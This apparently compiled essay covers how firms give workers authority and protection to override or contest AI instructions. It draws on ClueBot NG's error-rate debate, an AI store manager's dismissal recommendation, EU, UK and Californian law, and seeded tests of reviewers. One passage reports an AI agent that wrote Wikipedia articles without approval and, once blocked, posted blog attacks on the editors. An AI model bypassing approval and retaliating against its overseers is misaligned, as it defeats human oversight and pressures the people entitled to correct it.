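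Complete freedom to decide how much to rely on AI also has a drawback. In an online experiment reported in *Does Autonomy Make People Try Less Hard?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, participants made predictions with AI advice. Those who had full control over how much weight to give the advice tended to stay close to their initial weight, so someone who trusts the system too little at first may never learn that it deserves more trust.

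One way to use this evidence is to base the decision on whether the person has information the system lacks. If the warehouse manager can name a missing fact, such as a second lorry on Saturday, she can override the roster immediately. If she merely dislikes the roster, she can pause it and ask a colleague to look. The Allegheny staff's behaviour suggests that needing a supervisor's approval doesn't stop people from rejecting bad output, but the colleague has to be easy to reach, because people correct fewer errors when doing so takes extra effort. Nobody has tested this rule, and some experienced staff can recognise a bad plan before they can explain what is wrong with it.

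### Giving authority early or late

New employees are the least likely to know enough to improve on the system's instructions, so a firm may not want to let them override it until they have learned the job. An experiment by Frank Ma, Stijn Masschelein and Vincent Chong suggests that this restriction could slow their learning.

HRD's *AI made better with a human touch* describes a study in which 161 people did a series of online tasks that simulated work with an AI system. In each round, participants could use the tool's output or, if they had the authority, override it and rely on their own judgement. Some had this authority from the start and others received it later. The researchers also varied whether participants earned incentive pay.

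*Early autonomy over AI boosts employee motivation* (University of Auckland, 2024) reports that participants who could override the system early were more motivated and learned more about the task. Early authority combined with incentive pay worked best. The researchers believe these participants gained a deeper understanding of how the system reached its decisions. An employee who has to accept every output has little reason to work out when it is wrong, and may have stopped checking by the time she is allowed to override it.

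The university's account gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how much a firm would gain. Mistakes in an online task also harm nobody, whereas a trainee loan officer who overrides sound decisions can cost a bank a lot of money. A firm can get some of the benefit without that risk by letting trainees practise overriding the system from their first day on past cases with known outcomes. It can then let them decide small live cases and raise the limit as their record improves.

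This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the INSEAD experiment. People can learn from freedom if they have a reason to be accurate and soon find out whether they were right. Otherwise, they can settle into a habit. But the experiments used different tasks, and neither followed real employees over months.

### How objections changed ClueBot NG

An override corrects one case, but the system may repeat the mistake the next day. Escalation can reach someone able to change the system. This happened on Wikipedia in 2010, when volunteers introduced ClueBot NG, a program that automatically removes vandalism from articles. It judged people's edits and reversed some within seconds, so it acted somewhat like an AI supervisor.

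A January 2026 study in *MIS Quarterly* examined weeks of public debate about whether to approve the bot. The University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss* summarises its findings. Editors objected to the bot's mistakes, and its developers refined its rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its judgements. Ordinary editors couldn't alter the program, but they could appeal to the committee that decided what bots may do, and the committee could go back to the developers.

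Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010) records part of that debate. The developers first allowed the bot to remove up to 0.5% of legitimate edits, then lowered the limit to 0.25% after early objections. One editor pointed out that this still meant a lot of mistakes. If a tenth of all edits were vandalism and the bot removed 60% of it, one removal in 28 would be wrong, or about 90 a day. He argued that most of the people affected were newcomers, who might never come back.

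Another editor asked for a rate of 0.1%. A developer replied that he wouldn't go below 0.25% without a consensus or a decision from the committee, but he made the change later that night. He later wrote that he was making such changes partly because the debates took up so much of his time, so persistence may have influenced him as much as the argument did.

The change had a price. Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG* gives the share of vandalism that the bot caught at each setting. For 100,000 edits, a tenth of them vandalism, the figures imply:

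| Legitimate edits wrongly removed | Vandalism caught | Vandal edits removed | Legitimate edits removed | Share of removals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 55% | 5,500 | 225 | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 40% | 4,000 | 90 | 2.2% |

Sparing 135 legitimate edits meant leaving another 1,500 vandal edits for people to find. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how one weighs discouraging newcomers against taking up volunteers' time. These figures don't include the effect of a final filter that prevented some wrong removals. The University of Colorado Boulder's account gives a higher catch rate for the bot, about 70%.

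The new error rate was also less certain than it sounded. The developer based it on a test in which the bot removed none of 963 legitimate edits. Even a true rate of 0.31% would produce that result about one time in 20, so at first nobody could be sure that the change had brought the rate below 0.25%.

An editor asked for a useful limit that ClueBot NG already had. The bot wouldn't reverse the same person's edits to the same article twice in one day, so anyone could override it by making the edit again. Vandals could do this too, and the developers were reluctant to advertise the rule in repeat warnings. One person whose edit the bot had removed hadn't realised he could restore it, and he found the procedure for reporting mistakes so daunting that he didn't bother, so a low number of appeals may only mean that people have given up.

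During the dispute, one user switched the bot off with an emergency control, then switched it back on about a day later. The control was meant for unexpected behaviour, but the bot was working at the error rate its developers had chosen. An emergency stop is a poor way to settle what that rate should be, because the outcome depends on who used the control last. The committee process was better because both sides could present evidence before the committee decided.

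Wikipedia's volunteers still stop automated contributors that bypass approval. In March 2026 they blocked TomWikiAssist, an AI agent that had been writing articles without permission, and it responded with blog posts criticising the editors, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026).

Employees under an AI supervisor may have a harder time than Wikipedia's editors, who argued in public, could address the developers directly and didn't depend on the bot for a living. If a warehouse buys its scheduling software from an outside supplier, a worker who complains that it schedules too little rest may reach a manager who can correct this week's roster but can't change the rest rule. The warehouse needs either somebody who can change the rule or a contract that obliges the supplier to change it on request. It also needs to set a date by which the worker will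 get an answer.

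## Giving people the authority and protection to refuse

A clerk who can hold a payment may not do so if she expects a reprimand whenever the payment turns out to be sound. She may hold far too many if she expects to be blamed for every fraud the AI agent lets through. Her choice depends on who has authority over an instruction and who answers for the result. In the workplaces Lee and colleagues studied, employers often introduced AI systems to raise productivity, and the workers' new responsibilities emerged only afterwards.

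### How compliance became the default

The study's distinction between AI systems that act as assistants, arbiters and managers came from interviews with six doctors, five bank employees and five people whose work an AI system organised or guided. The last group included two crew members at a chain and a recruiting director. Each interview lasted about an hour and a half and took place at work, where participants showed how they used the system.

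The doctors' software suggested diagnoses or marked possible abnormalities, and the doctors made the decisions. They mainly wanted help checking its output. One radiologist wished the software would warn him when a scan was of poor quality or didn't resemble the scans used to train it.

Accountability-authority asymmetry, in which a worker answers for an outcome that the AI system decided, was easiest to see in the banks, where software approved or refused loans and staff told the customers. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," said one banker. A loan officer had two customers in very similar situations, one approved and the other refused, and could only tell them he didn't know why. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical costs or natural disasters, where they thought the software had missed something important. The managers had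 few ways to add that information or change the result.

Where AI directed the work, organisations could discourage refusal without forbidding it. One crew member said someone came in weekly to check that staff were following the system. The recruiting director's team usually accepted the software's recommendation. "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team," he said. Accepting the recommendation required no explanation, so someone who was busy and had only mild doubts had a good reason to keep quiet.

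The other crew member wanted to know why the same colleague always worked at the bar. He suspected that the system favoured faster workers but had no way to find out. His complaint was about a pattern, so a right to reject one day's assignment wouldn't have settled it. He also talked less with managers and colleagues than before, so he had fewer chances to raise the question informally.

Sixteen interviews can show how such pressure works, but not how common it is. All the participants worked in the United States, and the researchers recruited them through university mailing lists and workplace flyers. Each role also corresponds almost entirely to one line of work, so the doctors' greater freedom may come more from the norms of medicine than from how their employers set up the software. The researchers didn't interview the executives who chose the systems. They cite another 2026 study, by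 Özdemir and colleagues, which found a similar asymmetry among frontline supervisors.

### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can end up taking the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. She called this position a moral crumple zone because it protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples included the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

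A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. American accident investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Although she was at fault, she was the only one to receive a criminal penalty.

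The prospect of such blame can make a worker either more or less willing to refuse. Let q be the chance that an instruction is wrong, F the trouble she gets into for following a wrong one, W the trouble for refusing a sound one, and E the effort of explaining any refusal. If she wants to avoid trouble, she refuses when:

q·F > E + (1 − q)·W

which is the same as:

q > (E + W) ÷ (F + W)

| Arrangement (invented points of trouble) | F | W | E | She refuses when the chance of a fault exceeds |
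|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The system told me to" is an accepted excuse | 1 | 5 | 1 | 100%, so never |
| She takes the blame when the system fails | 20 | 5 | 1 | 24% |
| The same, but mistaken objections carry no penalty | 20 | 0 | 1 | 5% |
| One failure could end her career, and mistaken objections carry no penalty | 100 | 0 | 1 | 1% |

If a mistake costs the firm £1,000 and a needless refusal costs it £40, the firm would want her to refuse when the chance of a fault exceeds about 3.8%. The third arrangement comes closest to that threshold. Under the first, she carries out instructions that she is almost sure are wrong. Under the last, she refuses whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 1%, so she refuses even an average instruction, because 2% of the invented firm's instructions are wrong.

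The example suggests why "hold people accountable" is poor advice on its own, although people don't calculate like this and nobody has measured these quantities in a workplace. More blame for failures makes staff more willing to refuse, and beyond some point they refuse too often. Protecting staff who object mistakenly has little effect if they face no consequences for following a bad instruction.

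### Quiet resistance

A worker who expects trouble whether they follow an instruction or refuse it may look for a way to resist it covertly. The crew member who complained about the bar said that he and his colleagues followed the system for a while after a check, then went back to working as they liked. Lee and colleagues also cite Cheon and Erickson's 2025 study of "work games" in warehouses, in which workers undermine the metrics while appearing to comply.

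Drivers can also manipulate the software that sets their pay. In 2019, Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, told the television station WJLA that they switched off their apps at the same time so the software would detect a shortage and raise fares. They thought ordinary fares paid too little. The companies' data would have shown a shortage of drivers and then a recovery, but no sign that the drivers had objected to their pay.

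Quiet resistance can make the data misleading as well as uninformative. Suppose warehouse software sends staff along a route that takes 12 minutes because its map lacks a new door. The staff use the door, finish in nine minutes and scan the items in the expected order, so the software records that the official route takes nine minutes and makes this the target. A new employee who follows the instructions then misses the target every time. If somebody had objected openly, the firm could have corrected the map.

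Quietly ignoring instructions also distorts the override rate. If staff openly reject two instructions in 100 and quietly ignore another 15, the log will show 2%, and managers may conclude that staff are happy with the system. They also cannot tell whether the 15 ignored instructions were wrong or merely unpopular.

Quiet resistance has advantages for workers because it takes effect immediately and needs nobody's permission. An employer that punishes it without offering a safer way to object will probably lead workers to hide it more carefully. The employer would learn more by asking staff, anonymously if necessary, which instructions they ignore and why.

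### The dismissal at Andon Market

At Andon Market, the San Francisco shop, staff could dispute an AI manager's instructions, but people also backed its decisions. After Andon Labs prompted the agent, Luna, to look up its own attendance rules, it reconsidered the case of the employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that Luna first recommended a formal warning, then dismissal.

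People at the company reviewed Luna's recommendation to dismiss the employee and carried it out, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Co-founder Lukas Petersson said they would have stepped in if the decision had been illegal or unethical, and that a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner. The Next Web and Ynet describe months of escalating warnings and extra training before the dismissal, but The Star reports that Luna took weeks to act.

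As the legal employer, Andon Labs had final authority over the dismissal and legal responsibility for it. It guarantees the workers' pay, and in its launch announcement it promised that "No one’s livelihood depends on an AI’s judgment alone", followed by "For now" (Fortune, 2026). Andon Labs runs the shop to find out how AI agents fail, and an ordinary employer is unlikely to watch its software so closely.

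The workers' accounts suggest that they didn't find Luna intimidating. Felix Johnson, the store lead, told Bloomberg that Luna offered him $21 an hour and he negotiated $24, according to Accounting Today. When Luna unexpectedly cancelled shifts, people at Andon Labs worked out how to pay the affected workers.

In Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026), another employee described Luna as "a damn near non-entity". He said the job was the easiest he had ever had, and Luna's failure to make the shop profitable troubled him more than his colleague's dismissal. But Luna had hired only three people before the dismissal, and all of them could turn to the humans at Andon Labs. Neither Pirate Wires nor The Next Web quotes the dismissed employee, who had the most reason to dispute the decision.

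An undemanding manager doesn't necessarily give staff much authority. In June, two visitors tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. The employee in the shop could disagree with Luna about pay and shifts, but couldn't take cash or a card because nobody had authorised it. The visitors spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, and the mugs arrived broken.

### What the law requires

Most of the relevant laws protect people affected by automated decisions. Fewer protect the employees who oversee the systems, and almost none give employees a general right to refuse a system's instructions.

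| Law | Date | Who benefits | Protection for someone who objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies since 25 May 2018 | People subject to significant, fully automated decisions | A right to contest the decision |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Rules on automated decisions in force since 5 February 2026 | The same group, in the UK | A right to contest the decision |
| EU Platform Work Directive | National laws due by 2 December 2026 | Platform workers and the staff who oversee the software | A ban on dismissal and other penalties |
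| California SB 947 | In force from 1 July 2027 | Employees facing discipline or dismissal | A ban on retaliation for using the law's rights |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Duties for employment systems apply from 2 December 2027 | People affected by high-risk systems | Authority for overseers, without job protection in these articles |

#### The AI Act and the GDPR

Article 14 of the AI Act covers the design of high-risk systems, while Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses such a system at work. It must also suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it according to the provider's instructions creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

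The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. Union Syndicale's *Worker Protection Under The EU AI ACT* explains that they cover software for recruitment, candidate screening, performance monitoring and decisions about terms of employment. The warehouse manager's scheduler may be covered if it assigns shifts according to people's behaviour or personal traits. The clerk's purchasing agent probably isn't, because paying invoices is not on the list. Article 26 requires overseers to have authority, but it doesn't prevent an employer from punishing them for using it. EU whistleblower rules protect people who report breaches of the Act, but someone who disputes whether a roster is sensible is seldom reporting lawbreaking.

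Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

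Organisations could easily avoid Article 22 of the GDPR if any click by an employee counted as human involvement. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had dismissed several drivers by automated decision, because human involvement was little more than symbolic. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws still fall short on the quality of oversight and on the overseer's place in an organisation's governance. If a bank employee merely announces the software's refusal, the customer may therefore be able to use Article 22, but the article gives the employee no power to change the result.

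#### The Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive offers the clearest protection for someone who overrides an AI system. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the people who oversee a platform's automated decisions must have the competence, training and authority to override them. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing this job. It must also employ enough people for effective oversight. Only a human may decide to suspend or terminate a worker's account.

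Couriers and drivers can ask the platform to explain an automated decision and can discuss it with a contact person who has the authority to deal with it. They can also request a review of the most important decisions, such as a refusal to pay, and the platform must reply in writing, with reasons, within two weeks. If a worker shows facts suggesting that the platform dismissed her for using these rights, the platform must prove that it had another reason. This rule matters because a worker can rarely prove her employer's motive.

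These rights let workers contest a decision, but don't generally let them decline an order the app assigns. In Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), workers in various countries said that ratings, bonuses and similar pressures had pushed them to accept unsafe orders. The directive does forbid platforms from using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health.

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had implemented the directive by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to an EUobserver count reported in 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of it, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status. In late November, eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft, according to Human Rights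 Watch.

The delay matters because a worker generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law implements it. The European Commission can take late governments to court, but this is slow. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay in adopting the whistleblower rules, which had been due in 2021.

The directive covers more than delivery and taxi apps. According to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*, it applies to a company that provides a service at least partly online at customers' request, organises individuals' paid work as an essential part of that service, and uses automated monitoring or decisions. A cleaning or translation agency could meet these conditions. A warehouse that uses software to schedule its own employees probably wouldn't, so its manager would have no protection under the directive for rejecting a roster.

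#### The United Kingdom and California

In February 2026, the UK began allowing organisations to make fully automated decisions about people in most circumstances, provided that no sensitive data such as health records or union membership is involved. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as fully automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so it may still count as one if a reviewer simply approves everything.

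California's governor signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. It bans employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, according to The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. If an employer relies primarily on the system, a person must corroborate the result with the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews. The employer can't use a result that the reviewer fails to corroborate or finds misleading. The law doesn't define "primarily", so the courts will probably have to define it.

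The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reports an employee for chronic absence when she is on protected leave. The reviewer has to find this out, and the employer may not dismiss her because of that report. The article says SB 947 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but that is the date for two related laws. SB 947 takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

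The law also bans retaliation against employees who use their rights under it or help to enforce it. It is less clear whether this protects a manager who refuses to corroborate a dismissal. The law does not cover everyday instructions such as shift assignments, but it could still help a worker who ignores a roster, because her employer must have a person check the facts before disciplining her if it relies primarily on a software report.

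If Andon Labs dismissed someone on Luna's recommendation after July 2027, a person would have to check the 17 late arrivals against the time records and ask, for instance, whether anyone had approved the lateness. The company would also have to tell the employee in writing that it had relied primarily on an AI system, and name someone who could provide more information.

#### Dangerous work

The strongest rights to refuse are older than these laws and don't depend on who or what gave the order. A 1989 EU directive protects workers who leave their post because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger, and British law has a similar rule. In 1980, the US Supreme Court upheld such a right in *Whirlpool v. Marshall*. Two maintenance workers had refused to step onto a raised wire screen through which a colleague had recently fallen to his death. Their employer sent them home without pay for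 the rest of the shift and reprimanded them in writing.

A warehouse worker could rely on the same principle if software sent her under an unstable stack of pallets. But the danger must be serious and immediate, so the principle doesn't cover most of the bad instructions an employee is likely to receive.

### A role description for the person who checks

Because these laws leave gaps, a firm has to write much of the protection into its own procedures. For the clerk who checks the purchasing agent's payments, the role description might include the following:

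| Requirement | What the firm promises | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | She has handled supplier payments herself and practises on past cases | The firm gives the job to whoever is free |
| Time | She has an average of six minutes per check and no target for approvals | The agent's output grows but her hours don't |
| Information | She can open the order, the contract and the material that the agent read | She sees only the agent's summary |
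| Power to stop | She can hold any payment without permission | The software sends it to a colleague |
| No penalty | An honest objection never counts against her, even if it proves mistaken | Her bonus depends on how quickly payments go out |

The first four rows broadly follow what EU law requires for people who oversee high-risk systems or platforms. Information is also useful after a decision has been made. In a Spanish case described by Union Syndicale, a worker had an automated dismissal reversed by using log data to show that a data-entry error had triggered it.

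The promise of no penalty should cover any objection made in good faith, meaning that the clerk honestly doubts the instruction and gives her real reason. She doesn't have to be right or have the strongest argument. If she holds a payment because she dislikes the colleague who ordered it, the firm can discipline her, but the manager should have to show evidence of that motive. The firm could borrow the directive's rule on proof, so that a manager who penalises her within six months of an objection must show an unrelated reason.

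If an AI supervisor also rates the clerk, her objections must not affect the rating. However, staff who no longer fear a bad rating may also ignore sound instructions more often, just as people in the charity experiments followed decent recommendations less closely when nobody evaluated their response.

The coins task suggested that colleagues' attitudes may matter as much as the written promise. A manager could therefore tell the team each month about a useful objection and an honest but mistaken one, so that new clerks see that neither objector got into trouble.

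The description should also state in advance what the clerk is responsible for. If she makes the required checks and a fraud still gets through, the manager who chose the agent and the checks should be responsible, but she should be responsible if she logs a phone call she never made. If a bank employee only passes on the software's refusals, it would be fair for the firm either to let her send the case, with the missing facts, to somebody who can change the result, or to have that person explain the refusal to the customer.

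### The employers' case against a broad right to refuse

Employers have good reasons to resist a rule that lets anyone decline any AI-generated instruction. People's work often depends on other people's work. A supply chain analyst told Lee and colleagues that when someone ignores the system, "it breaks everything for everyone else". If each of nine warehouse workers independently had a 3% chance of refusing an assignment on a given day, at least one would refuse on 24% of days. In a team of 40, that would happen on 70% of days. Each time, somebody would have to find a replacement, who may not want to do the task either.

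People's judgement is not always better than the software's. In a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, the managers who most often overruled a hiring test recruited people who left sooner. An employer might reasonably want evidence that its staff choose well before giving them a right to override the software.

Businesses also object to the paperwork. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier version of California's law in October 2025, calling it "overly broad" and criticising its "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). He also thought that its limits on the use of customer ratings could prevent employers from rewarding good work, and that forthcoming privacy rules would deal with part of the problem. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had argued that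 the bill's treatment of contractors would raise costs for small firms (Law360, *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*).

The employers won much of that argument. The 2026 law leaves out hiring, promotion and job assignments, and ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* notes that legislators also removed the protections for gig workers. In Europe, employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the Platform Work Directive.

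Another objection is that employees already have to follow a manager's reasonable and lawful instructions, and an employer that adopts a scheduling system has in effect made the system's instructions its own. It's hard to see why a worker should be freer to refuse an unwelcome shift just because software assigned it.

A manager can usually explain a shift, hear about the worker's sick child and change her mind. Many scheduling systems can't do this, and the person who installed one may never have seen the disputed instruction. A firm could therefore give staff the narrower right to have a named person review the instruction and either withdraw it or adopt it as her own. If she adopts it, the usual rules and limits on a manager's orders apply, so the worker may still refuse to do something illegal or seriously dangerous.

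This would restore the link between authority and accountability, because whoever insists on the instruction also answers for it. If staff in the invented firm used the right for 3% of the 2,000 weekly instructions and each case took six minutes, managers would spend six hours a week on them. Employers would still bear the cost of the delays. But the colleagues the supply chain analyst complained about were already ignoring the system without any right to do so, and a formal objection would at least have told him which instructions they weren't going to follow.

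## Testing whether the checks work

A firm can give its reviewers time, authority and protection and still not know whether they stop wrong instructions. The override rate doesn't measure this, because good and useless reviewers can override instructions equally often.

### Why the override rate misleads

The table uses the invented firm from earlier, with its 2,000 weekly instructions, 40 of them wrong. The first row assumes a 60% catch rate and a 5% false rejection rate, and the other rows change one thing at a time.

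| Situation | Wrong instructions stopped | Sound instructions stopped | Override rate | Wrong instructions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch 60% | 24 of 40 | 98 | 6.1% | 16 |
| Reviewers reject 122 at random | about 2 of 40 | about 120 | 6.1% | about 38 |
| Reviewers tire and catch 30% | 12 of 40 | 98 | 5.5% | 28 |
| The AI system makes half as many mistakes | 12 of 20 | 99 | 5.6% | 8 |

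If the override rate drops from 6.1% to about 5.5%, a manager can't tell whether the AI system has improved or the reviewers have stopped paying attention.

Some regulators nevertheless treat frequent agreement as a warning sign. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites European and British guidance under which a decision may count as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. An organisation could pass such a test by rejecting instructions at random. A minimum override rate would also pressure reviewers to reject sound instructions more often as the AI system improves.

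### Running a seeded test

For the clerks who approve the purchasing agent's payments, a seeded test, which plants known errors among the real requests, might work like this:

1. **Choose the errors.** An internal auditor collects past mistakes, frauds and near misses. She includes cases where something is missing, such as a credit note that the agent failed to deduct. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewing tools. Seven errors escaped every tool, and all seven were omissions. People may also find omissions especially hard to spot, according to *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations.
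2. **Make sure a reviewer could find each error.** A colleague who knows about the error looks for it using only the records that the clerks can open. If he can't find it, the auditor leaves it out of the score and reports that the clerks lack a record they need. She also grades how hard each error is to spot, so that she can compare one test with the next. Many organisations already do this for fake phishing emails with the NIST Phish Scale, which Dawkins and Jacobs, in *How to Scale a Phish*, examine.
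3. **Hide the errors in the normal flow.** The false requests look like the agent's own and arrive during working hours. Five a week would raise the share of wrong instructions from 2% to about 2.2%, whereas 50 in one week would more than double it and put the clerks on their guard. In a year-long phishing test, *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) limited each employee to ten fake emails and never repeated a template, to make the tests harder to predict.
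4. **Prevent real harm.** The payment software holds a secret list of the false requests and blocks them after approval. As a second safeguard, the account number on each one belongs to the firm. The agent can't read the list. The colleague named as the buyer knows about the test, so if a clerk rings him he answers as he would if the order were false. The auditor stays on call in case somebody wants to contact the police or accuse a real supplier.
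5. **Debrief the staff.** The clerks know that the firm runs tests, but not when. Once everyone due to receive a false request has dealt with it, the auditor shows them the record that exposed the error. A miss doesn't count against the clerk, or she will start rejecting anything that might be a test.

Some instructions are too dangerous to test this way. If a nurse might act on a false drug order before anyone can block it, the hospital should use a simulation.

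The firm also has to measure the false rejection rate over the same weeks, by investigating the ordinary instructions that the clerks rejected. Otherwise, a high catch rate may only mean that the clerks reject a lot of instructions. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so the tool that found the most errors, 71 of the 100, may also have raised the most needless objections.

### How precise a test of 50 errors is

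Suppose the clerks catch 30 of 50 seeded errors. Their measured catch rate is 60%, but with a different 50 they might have caught 27 or 34. A common approximation for the range of plausible true rates is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the measured rate and n is the number of errors. The formula gives a 95% interval of 46% to 74%, and a more accurate method, the Wilson interval, gives about 46% to 72%. Under the cost rule, the loss that justifies a £6 check is therefore between about £553 and £865.

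Halving the width of the interval requires four times as many errors. At five errors a week, reaching 200 would take 40 weeks, and the supplier may have replaced the AI model by then.

Showing improvement is even harder. If the clerks catch 36 of 50 errors after a training course, their measured rate has risen by 12 percentage points, but the true change could plausibly be from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 30. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 60% to 72%, the firm would need to test the clerks on about 240 errors before the course and 240 after it.

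Individual scores are even less reliable. Suppose five clerks each receive ten errors and each has a true catch rate of 60%. The chance that a given clerk catches four or fewer is 17%, and the chance that at least one of the five does so is about 60%. A manager who disciplined the lowest scorer would often be punishing a clerk who was as good as the others but had bad luck.

The average can also hide a serious weakness. The clerks might have caught 27 of 30 wrong amounts but only 3 of 20 missing documents. If nearly all of the agent's real mistakes are missing documents, the true catch rate is much closer to 15% than to the average of 60%. The auditor should report each kind of error separately and weight the results by how often each occurs in real work.

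### Test images in airport baggage scanners

Many airports run seeded tests during normal work. Their X-ray machines use threat image projection, which inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a passenger's bag and then gives the screener feedback. Real weapons are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no practice at spotting them, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

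The projected images also produce a score for each screener. At many airports, EU rules require anyone below a minimum score to take extra training and pass a test before returning to work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes a similar rule based on monthly results.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the projected threats. The researchers then asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images. After the researchers adjusted for how they had chosen the sample, 34% of the images showed a badly placed object or an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of images of bags.

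Unrealistic images make the test easier, but perhaps not by much. Even if the screeners had caught every unrealistic image, they would still have caught about 82% of the others. A greater worry may be that a real attacker would hide a weapon more cleverly than the software does. Riz à Porta and colleagues also warn that screeners might learn to look for signs of a projected image instead of for weapons. The clerks could similarly learn to recognise the tests if every false request came from a supplier with an oddly generic name.

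### Phishing tests and the limits of training

Many organisations send their staff fake phishing emails designed to trick people into clicking a link or revealing a password. Anyone who clicks usually sees a training page straight away. In several large studies, this training achieved little or nothing.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues report an eight-month trial in 2023 with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. They randomly assigned employees who clicked on a simulated phishing email to see either one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, only an error message. Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. People who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more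 conscientious to begin with.

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) also found training ineffective, in a study of 12,511 people at an American financial technology firm. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that the training could even make people more susceptible to phishing.

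Other studies have found benefits, and *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) describes the evidence as contradictory. This may be partly because some of the favourable studies had no untrained comparison group. In the trial by Ho and colleagues, some emails fooled 1–2% of recipients and others as many as 30%. A firm that sent an email that fooled 30% of recipients in January and a different one that fooled 2% in June would record a 93% fall in failures even if nobody had learned anything.

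Raw results can also mislead a firm about individuals. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 fake email campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees. People who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't clicked. After adjusting for lasting differences between people, the researchers estimated that clicking and seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Much of the 11-point gap therefore reflects those lasting differences, which a short lesson is unlikely to change.

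The page's design also mattered. Pages that addressed the emotions and mental shortcuts behind a click, or that urged people to report suspicious emails, largely removed the increase, while pages that marked the warning signs in the email made it slightly larger. A debrief for the clerks should probably cover what to do next time as well as what they missed.

Employ
ee reporting was more successful in the study by Lain and colleagues, where staff together detected new phishing campaigns quickly and kept reporting throughout. If 20 clerks receive requests based on the same forged invoice and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. A seeded test should therefore also measure how quickly the other requests are put on hold after one clerk reports the invoice. Reporting by a group doesn't help with an error that only one person sees.

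Reading email differs from reviewing payments because most people who receive a phishing email aren't looking for one. The training results may understate how much training helps reviewers who have the time and the duty to check, but they are a good reason to test again after a course instead of assuming that it worked.

### Planted errors in AI output

In two recent tests, researchers planted errors in AI output and asked professionals to review it. In the first, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025, 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patients' messages. Four drafts contained an inaccuracy or a potentially harmful omission. The doctors missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one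 reply with an error.

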